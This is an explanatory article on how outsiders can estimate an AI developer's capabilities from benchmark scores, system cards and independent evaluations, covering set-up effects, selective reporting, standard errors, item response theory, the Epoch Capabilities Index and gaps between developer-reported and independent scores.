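# Estimating an AI developer's capabilities from its public claims, demonstrations and releases

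## What is being estimated, and what can an outsider see?

When a company releases a new large AI model, it usually publishes an announcement, a table of test scores, some demonstrations and a longer technical document as evidence of what the model can do. Customers then get the model through an app or a programming interface. Buyers, investors, journalists and governments form much of their view of the technology from this material, nearly all of which the company chose. Independent evaluators, including non-profits and government bodies, try to use it to estimate capability, meaning what a system can do when someone prompts it competently and gives it tools and enough computing time.

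Most of the record consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. MMLU, for years a standard benchmark for language models, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. These scores are harder to interpret than exam marks, partly because the company often runs the test itself.

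### Product, model and internal model

"How good is this company's AI?" can refer to three different quantities, and people often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

An estimate can be about what the released product does for its users. This depends on the model, the default settings, the safeguards that make it refuse some requests, and how much computing the company will pay for on each answer. Products also change without much notice. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) points out that a name like GPT-4 covers a family of models, and that companies sometimes replace a more capable version with one that is cheaper and faster to run.

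Another quantity to estimate is what the model does under the best elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out a capability. A model that refuses a request in the product may still be able to fulfil it. This is why, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers frequently give US government testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Finding the best elicitation takes some trial and error. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step usually raises its scores, but Chan notes that Google's PaLM model often did worse that way.

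A developer may also have or use internal models that it has not released. Developers use such models for real work, but the public record mostly leaves them out. NIST reported that by May 2026 the US government's testers had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

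The quantity to estimate depends on who is asking. A hospital choosing software needs to know about the product. Someone worried about misuse needs to know what the model can do under strong elicitation, because a determined attacker will use it. Someone forecasting next year's releases would most like to know about the internal models. A developer's score table usually describes a model under settings the developer chose, which may not exactly match any of the three.

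### The public evidence, from weakest to strongest

1. A statement. Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3 Opus credited the model with "near-human levels of comprehension and fluency on complex tasks". An outsider can check whether this agrees with the company's other documents, and not much else.

2. A demonstration. It shows that the system produced a certain result at least once, under conditions that the company arranged. Without a count of the failed attempts, nobody outside can work out a success rate.

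3. A score table. Here an outsider can see which benchmarks appear, which are missing and which rival versions the company used for comparison. Chan did this with Claude 3 Opus and found that its table set the model against GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since brought out GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. A table of totals hides which questions the model got right. Without that detail, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues, it is hard to reason about what actually drives a score.

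4. A technical report or system card, the latter being a document on testing and safety that developers publish alongside a model. A good one adds the prompts, the number of attempts and the harness (the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory and collects its answers). Outsiders can then judge whether two scores are comparable. They still have to trust the numbers.

5. Access through a programming interface. Outsiders can now run the test themselves, or run a different one that the developer has never seen. But the company controls what sits behind the interface and can withdraw it. Chan gives the example of an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, that external researchers could no longer test at all. Contracts can get in the way too: Ho and Martin describe a law school whose licence for an AI platform prohibited it from any "test or review" of the system.

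6. Downloadable weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can keep a fixed copy, repeat a test years later, and train the model further to look for abilities that prompting alone does not reach.

7. Access before release. It can reach models that the public cannot, sometimes without their safeguards, and it is the only kind of evidence here that bears directly on internal models.

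This order is rough. For a test that others can repeat, downloadable weights are better than a few days with an unreleased model. Early access is also more limited in practice than it sounds. Testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with a usage cap. Developers give this access voluntarily, and Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". The testers also may not publish what they find, which is a problem for everyone else.

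### Who the outside evaluators are

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that tests models and tracks the results. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million in grants since June 2022 from its main donor, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics, and for a time was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *What is Epoch* that this "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models", and calls the late disclosure of the funding a mistake.

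METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer. Donations pay for most of its work, and it also has a small paid contract from the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free computing credits and model access from AI companies, so a company could still make its work harder by withholding either.

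The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, gets early access to AI models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, 2026). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and funds it with $10 million a year. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Its early access therefore currently adds little to the public record.

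Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, gets £66 million a year from the government and has more than 100 technical staff. It also gets access to leading models before deployment through its work with the companies.

Two other organisations add to the public record. ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks and scores new models on them. Artificial Analysis combines results from several benchmarks into a published index.

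### What goes into a published score

It helps to write a published score as a sum:

published score = capability on that test + effect of set-up + effect of selection + effect of contamination + chance

Capability on that test is the share of tasks the model would get right under competent elicitation, with no leaked answers. The set-up term covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and harness, and it can be negative, as when a tester prompts a model badly. Selection occurs when a developer publishes some results and withholds others because of how they came out, or tries several versions of a model and reports the best. Contamination is the presence of test tasks, answers or close copies in the training data. Chance is the remaining variation, because the same model would have scored a little differently on a different sample of equally hard questions or on a second run.

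An outsider sees the left-hand side of the equation and wants to estimate the first term on the right. The equation has five unknowns, so it can't be solved for that term on its own, and the outsider has to find separate evidence about each of the other four.

The test set-up can account for much of a reported lead. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, against 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus, a lead of 1.9 points. OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step but used scores obtained without such reasoning for the rivals. Chan reports that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' method, which leaves a lead of 0.4 points and attributes the other 1.5 to the set-up. OpenAI disclosed in its caption that GPT-4o had used step-by-step reasoning, but did not make clear that the other models had not.

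Of the four unwanted terms, only chance shrinks automatically as a test gets longer. Adding a thousand questions doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from a generous prompt or a leaked question collection. Selection is a partial exception. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of several equally good versions, a longer test reduces the bias because their scores differ less by chance, but it doesn't help if the developer reports only the tests that suit its model. The remedy for contamination is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks evaluators keep from developers. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in partnership with CAISSI, and being held out was a design requirement. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy says that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed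 ones.

### How large the chance term is

Chance is also the one term that an outsider can calculate from the published score. Suppose the questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, and the model answers each correctly with probability p. A single answer, marked 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n such answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error, the typical size of the chance term, is the square root of that:

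SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.0254, or about 2.5 percentage points. A rough 95% range is two standard errors either way, from 80% to 90%.

When two models both score near 85%, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times that of a single score, or about 3.6 points, so a lead of less than roughly seven points could be luck. That threshold is somewhat too high if both models answered the same questions, because models tend to fail on the same hard ones, but an outsider needs the question-by-question results to work out by how much.

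Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, or 792 in this case. The full GPQA, with 448 questions, would reduce it to 1.7 points. On MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, the standard error at a score of 87% is about 0.3 points. The 1.5-point set-up effect in the GPT-4o example was about five times that, far more than chance would be likely to produce. The remaining 0.4-point lead over Claude 3 Opus is about what chance could produce.

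### From a narrow result to a broad claim

Even if all four unwanted terms were zero, a score would describe performance on only one test, and companies tend to claim more than that. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, proposes a three-step check. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. The reader then writes the claim out in full and, finally, asks whether the test supports it. That means checking whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with established measures, captures the intended quality, carries over to other settings, and takes account of what happens when people act on the result.

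Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a test on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer such questions across the specialised sciences needs more evidence, because the test covers only three fields and has no open-ended questions. The claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported. For that claim, they would want tests of more varied kinds of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and results outside science, such as on logic puzzles. They also suggest checking scores against real graduate exams.

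They call these gradings subjective, and the last one may be a little strict. Models that do well on one hard test tend to do well on others, and the idea of a latent capability, a single unobserved quantity behind many scores, depends on this. A high GPQA score is therefore some evidence of wider ability, but results on the other tests establish that connection, and a company that cites GPQA alone has not shown it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence that they measure what their names suggest. That seems too strong when the aim is to track progress, since a badly named test can still show that one model outperforms another on its tasks.

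Government tests need the same check. DualChem is meant to help determine how much a novice gains from a model's help in chemistry. The roughly 30 models tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Those figures measure how often the models answer correctly, not what a novice could do with the answers.

### Why errors in both directions matter

The familiar worry is that developers will overstate their systems' capabilities, so that buyers pay for systems that fail at the job, investors fund the wrong company, and officials plan around abilities that do not exist. Laws have also started to depend on benchmark results. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses them to classify AI risk, and warn that poor measurement could lead to unnecessary restrictions on safe systems or a false sense of security about unsafe ones.

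The false sense of security comes from understatement, which gets less attention, perhaps because a modest claim sounds honest. Chan gives an example from safety research in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with the five stages of making a biological weapon, from initial idea to release. With the model, students did better at three stages and experts at all five. OpenAI analysed the stages as five separate tests, which raises the threshold for significance in each, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task, and that combining them gives a significant effect for people who already have some expertise. Correcting for multiple tests is standard practice, so although this choice led OpenAI to report a measurable increase in risk as a null result, it isn't evidence that anyone meant to play the danger down.

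## How are scores from different tests and dates combined into one estimate?

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to track AI capability over several years. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. Very hard tests can't separate weak models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and its stronger successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath can't show the progress between them.

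Models also rarely take the same tests, especially tests that came out years apart. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. With so many scores missing, a model that has taken only easy tests can have a misleadingly high average. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages can be badly wrong when results are sparse and tasks differ in difficulty, and that each problem makes the other worse.

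### Item response theory and CAISI's scale

Exam boards have long had to compare students who sat different papers. One method they use is item response theory (IRT), which estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI (2026) used the simplest version in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with AI models as the students and individual benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

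p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here θ_i is the model's capability, δ_j is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. One more unit of capability raises that chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%.

Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance, so the evaluator estimates both from the same grid of successes and failures. The usual method starts with rough guesses and has a computer adjust them repeatedly. If only the strongest models solve a task, its estimated difficulty goes up. Solving such tasks then raises a model's estimated capability, which changes the estimated difficulty of the tasks it failed. The adjustments stop when no further change would make the observed results more probable. In the basic, unweighted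 form, the predicted number of successes among the tasks a model attempted then equals its actual number of successes. The calculation leaves out tasks the model never attempted, so a gap in the grid doesn't count as a failure.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Each evaluator therefore picks a convenient scale. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A 50% chance means odds of 1. Adding 200 points raises the odds to 3, a 75% chance, and another 200 raises them to 9, a 90% chance. This is close to the Elo scale in chess, where 200 points multiply the odds by about 3.2.

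CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. A difference of 261 points multiplies the odds of success by 3^(261/200) ≈ 4.2, so on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 81% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini had no result on ARC-AGI-2, one of the nine tests, because of technical problems, so CAISI used the other eight to estimate its score at 749.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

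CAISI runs its own tests and can record the outcome of each task, while most outsiders have only total scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes and updates, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind and had funding from the latter, give the formula as

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small rise in capability takes a model from solving almost none of them to almost all. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope and stays useful for longer.

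Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimise the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they give WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It also adjusts scores for guessing before the fit. On a four-option test, where random guessing averages 25%, a score of 85% becomes (85 − 25)/75 = 80%.

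The curve also shows why saturated tests are of little use. At a score of 50%, one extra percentage point corresponds to a capability gain of 0.04/α_b. At 95%, it corresponds to 0.21/α_b, about five times as much, so a few lucky answers can look like a large difference in capability. At the other end of the curve, nearly all scores on the newest benchmarks are still close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method somewhat overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

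### A worked example with a missing score

Suppose three models have taken an easy test and a hard one, except that model A never took the hard one. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 75% | 25% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% |

Let both tests have a slope of 1, and set the easy test's difficulty to 0. Model B's odds drop ninefold, from 3 on the easy test to 1/3 on the hard one. Model C's odds also drop ninefold, from 9 to 1. The hard test is therefore ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units more difficult. Model A's odds on the easy test are 1, so its odds on the hard test should be 1/9, a score of 10%. The capabilities of Models A, B and C are 0, 1.1 and 2.2.

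Simple averages would put A level with B at 50%, although B beat A by 25 points on the only test they both took.

This comparison depends on B and C having taken both tests. If A had taken only the easy test and the others only the hard one, no calculation could show whether A was better than the others. Anthropic ran into a milder form of this problem when it built its own version of the ECI with internal tests. According to the online note *Epoch AI*, the link between the internal and public data is too sparse for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable.

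The example also has too few scores to test its assumptions. If the hard test's slope can vary, the formula has five free numbers to match five scores, so it will fit almost any results perfectly. Real data contain many more scores than free numbers, so a poor fit is at least visible. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

### Is one number enough?

The method assumes that a single latent capability underlies all the scores, and there is decent evidence for this as an approximation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, although some of that correlation arises because the data span several years and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate.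 The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. The ECI now includes METR's results among its inputs, so repeating this comparison with the current index would be partly circular.

Models from the same company tend to depart from the formula's predictions on the same tests. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Someone choosing a programming assistant should probably look at programming scores and ignore the index.

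More dimensions would capture such differences but make the estimates less stable. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into four dimensions and estimates when AI will pass various levels of human performance. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved those dates by a few months to years.

### From points to months

People often want to know how many months one developer is behind another, which is easier to grasp than a difference in points. The conversion requires a reference, and the choice matters a lot. Take Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one with downloadable weights) that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026 it has an ECI of 151.0, and the frontier, meaning the best score so far, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Those figures support at least four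 answers:

| Rule | Reference | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a frontier model first scored higher | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Time since the latest frontier model that it outscores | GPT-5 Pro (150.3), 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Gap to the best model on release day, at 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 6.5 months |
| The same calculation three days later | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 9.2 months |

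These estimates are all valid, but they measure different things. The upper two rows date when the frontier reached Kimi K2.6's level, while the lower two estimate how long the frontier would take, at its recent pace, to rise from that level to its current one. The two methods would agree if the frontier rose steadily, but it moves in jumps, and a single release three days later added almost three months to the lag.

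The pace is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. For models without extended reasoning, Epoch AI found a pace of only 6 points a year. At that pace, the 6.5 months in the table would become 15. CAISI smooths out the jumps by fitting a trend line through the frontier models, and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

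In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index many times, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

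This rule is generous to open-weight models because one can count as level with a rival that is probably better. Noisier data will also tend to shorten the estimated lag. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

Other test suites mostly give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score threshold, usually at steps of five percentage points. The lag was 8–10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4–6 months on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of 6–7 months for cyber-security and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb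 (2026) found a shorter lag of 3.4 months for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index.

The contrast between private and public tests suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. But private tests can also make open-weight models look further behind than they are, because evaluators who want to protect their questions often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath may also have raised the closed models' results. On balance, four months looks more like the low end of a plausible range than the middle.

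The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and the ECI both run programming tests in a simple standard harness, while developers train their models to work in more elaborate ones such as Claude Code. A standard harness makes scores comparable, but it can understate how well a model performs in the software it was built for.

### Who produced the scores in the ECI

The ECI's current inputs cover 59 benchmarks, counting the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately. According to Epoch AI's documentation, they come from three kinds of source:

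- Epoch AI runs 13 itself, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.
- It takes 32 from outside leaderboards, such as ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and METR's time horizons.
- For 14 it relies on scores from the developers. These are mostly older tests, such as MMLU, WinoGrande and the school mathematics test GSM8K.

Epoch AI accepts that developers' figures "might be cherry-picked in order to make the model look better", and that relying on them alone could bias the index. It argues that its own results and those from independent leaderboards are reported whatever they turn out to be. This is fairly convincing for recent models, because they are close to the maximum score on most of the developer-reported tests, and scores that high have little influence on the fit. It is less convincing for models from 2023, which depend more on those tests.

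Scores on an outside leaderboard don't always come from independent runs, either. *How far behind are open models* classes Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, as submission-based, with harnesses that vary between entries. The ECI includes a version of Terminal-Bench.

IRT cannot correct for selective reporting by itself. In the invented example, the formula predicted 10% for model A's missing score on the hard test. If A's developer had run that test, got 2% and not published the result, the formula would still predict 10%, because it assumes that whether a score is published does not depend on how high it is.

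Epoch AI also combines results from a model's different settings, such as levels of reasoning effort, and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. That is reasonable for an index of what models can do at their best. However, the highest of several noisy scores will on average be somewhat too high, and more so for models tested at more settings.

### How much each test should count

Under equal weighting, how much each test counts depends on how people happen to divide up the tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit, even though the questions would be the same. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas the same weight and then divides that equally among the area's benchmarks. If the nine tests listed in its DeepSeek evaluation were the only ones, each of the three mathematics contests would count for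 a fifteenth of the total, while the only cyber-security test and the only abstract-reasoning test would each count for a fifth. Interconnects objects that a few such tests have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) tests a way to keep groups of similar benchmarks from counting too heavily in a combined ranking. The method uses a language model to compare written descriptions of the benchmarks, then gives less weight to those that resemble many others. If one benchmark appears four times and resembles no others, each copy gets a quarter of the usual weight. Lin and Lin applied the method to 5,371 developer-published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only about 10% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. When they added complete copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 0.63 places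 in the ranking, compared with 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight.

The benefit of giving similar tests less weight can reverse when models have reported scores on different tests. Suppose a collection has four near-identical programming tests, each with a weight of a quarter, and one mathematics test with a weight of 1. Programming and mathematics count equally for a model with reported scores on all five, but programming counts for only a fifth of the total for a model with scores on just one programming test and the mathematics test. Lin and Lin calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the tests for which it has reported scores, and this removed the reversal in their controlled trials.

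Their weighting did not noticeably improve predictions of scores held back from the fit. Using more of the available benchmarks did help, raising the rank correlation with the held-back results by about 0.035 compared with using a selection of ten. So an evaluator has good reason to keep most of the evidence and control for duplicates, but shouldn't expect reweighting to make the estimates much more accurate. Reweighting also doesn't recover results that a developer left out.

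### Why old estimates change

Because the ECI fits all the results together, a model's ECI score can change even if nobody has retested it. Suppose a fourth model is added to the invented example and scores 75% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Its odds of a correct answer are only three times lower on the hard test, which suggests that the hard test is easier than it first appeared. The new fit would lower that test's estimated difficulty, and the estimates for B and C would fall too.

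Scores in the real index shift in a similar way. Between Epoch AI's tables of May and September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 156.6 to 154.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro from 159.4 to 161.7. The gap between them grew from 2.7 points to 7.1, or from about two months of progress to six at 14 points a year. New test results probably account for some of this and refitting for the rest, but the published totals don't separate the two. Changes of method can also shift scores. An older table listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, at 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. The index now gives the model one score, 146.9. Anyone tracking a developer over time should therefore compare models within one edition of the index and keep dated copies.

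Tests sometimes contain errors. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest level, and has since published a corrected second version. If a model has taken both versions of a benchmark, only the corrected score enters the ECI. If a model has only the old score, Epoch AI rescales it so that the highest score possible on the faulty test counts as 100%. With 43% of the problems faulty, a score of 30% becomes 30/57 ≈ 53%, and 50% becomes about 88%. The gap between two models with these scores grows from 20 percentage points to 35, so the correction can change how far apart models appear as well as how difficult the test looks.

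In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The ECI doesn't use that test, but an index that did would have to drop it or give it less weight, and either choice would change the estimates for models already released.

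## How closely do developers' scores match independent runs, and why do they differ?

The most direct way to check a developer's score is for someone else to run the same model on the same test. The reporting gap is the developer's score minus the independent one. A gap can come from differences in set-up, chance, or the developer's choice of what to report. Contamination usually causes no gap, because a model that saw the answers in training will do just as well when an outsider runs the test.

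Most scores are never compared with an independent run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences can go in either direction, so the figure doesn't show that developers report scores that are too high.

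Developers' own reports don't help much in checking their scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In eight reports, developers reran rival models under a single set-up, as Mistral did for its 7B model, but in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. When scores are copied, part of a reported lead may come from differences in set-up, as it did for GPT-4o.

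### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI checked eight developers on GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test. For each, it took the best model it had tested itself and looked up the published score.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
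| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA result for that model, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. That leaves seven comparisons that use a developer's own score.

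The statistical test divides each gap by the standard error of the independent score. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.55. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The largest is Llama 4 Maverick's, at exactly 1, so none of the gaps is significant. Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

The data support the weaker conclusion that none of these developers inflated this score by a lot. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, the measured gap has to exceed about 4 to 6 points for the test to detect it, and the test would miss a true gap of that size half the time. A developer that added two points to every score would usually pass. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than the independent ones, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points, but distinguishing a bias of that size from luck would require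 pooling results from many more releases.

The developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so the gaps are probably less noisy than they appear in the table. An outsider would need question-by-question results to tell how much less noisy.

Agreement is also easy to reach on GPQA Diamond. It is a multiple-choice test with no tools and little setup, so competent testers have few ways to run it differently.

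### 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks

A study with more tests found a larger gap. In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow at the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair covering one model on one benchmark. Developers' scores were on average 5.0 percentage points higher than independent ones (95% range 3.5 to 6.6). He found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers, with the p-value given as 0.29 on the project's home page and 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026).

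According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the developers' scores come mainly from LLM Stats (2,315 scores), a site that collects them from papers and announcements. The independent scores come mainly from Artificial Analysis (5,031 scores), which runs its own tests. An Epoch AI database supplies another 353, about half of them from developers.

These sources often use different names for the same model. A language model therefore sorts the names, first by company and then by model, and gives each match a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.85, it repeats the matching three times with more randomness. The match stands if all three attempts agree, and otherwise goes to manual review or is dropped. Benchmark names go through the same process, to avoid treating, for example, the 2024 and 2025 editions of a mathematics contest as one test.

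Each surviving pair then gets a grade. A Gold pair has the same model, benchmark version and testing method. In a Silver pair, one of these is uncertain, and in a Bronze pair, the two testers are known to have used different methods. The data run to 21 March 2026.

On the website, *How We Built This* illustrates a matched pair with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The caption calls this 0.2-point gap "typical" of the average bias. A gap that small can't be typical if the average is 5.0 points and the 95% range starts at 3.5. The 5.0 figure appears on two pages, one of which gives the range, so the caption is probably a mistake. The 0.2-point gap describes only this pair and would be misleading if quoted as the study's result.

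The distribution of gaps is skewed, with a tail of large positive ones, so many pairs may still have small gaps. If the pairs are independent, the width of the 95% range implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Subtracting five points from every developer's score would therefore be a poor correction, because it would make most of the accurate scores too low and leave the worst ones far too high.

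It is also hard to know how much of the five points comes from developers and how much from mismatched set-ups. When a source doesn't describe its method, SPAR relies on a language model to judge whether two methods match, and developers describe their methods badly. Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test in results that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

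SPAR lists several other limits. The study used a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify matches. It can only include models that have both kinds of score, and it can't detect training on the test questions. An internal audit listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards the reasoning variants of models. This bias could matter because comparing a developer's score with extended reasoning on to an outsider's score with it off would produce a large gap caused only by the difference in settings.

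The study is decent evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher than those from standardised independent runs. It is much weaker evidence that developers exaggerate, because honest testers can also get quite different results.

### How honest measurements come apart

An article in Epoch AI's newsletter compares how four public software packages run GPQA Diamond. The packages use differently worded instructions, and their default temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, ranges from 0 to 1. These differences don't matter much. In the article's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and repeated runs of an identical set-up varied by about as much.

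The harness matters more, especially when the model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. A weak harness can make a task harder than necessary, but evaluators who adapt the harness to each model risk tuning it to the test.

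Even the programming interface can affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax reports a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, in which a model interacts with a simulated user. Both companies were measuring the benefit of their own interfaces, so an independent test would be useful, especially of the MiniMax figure.

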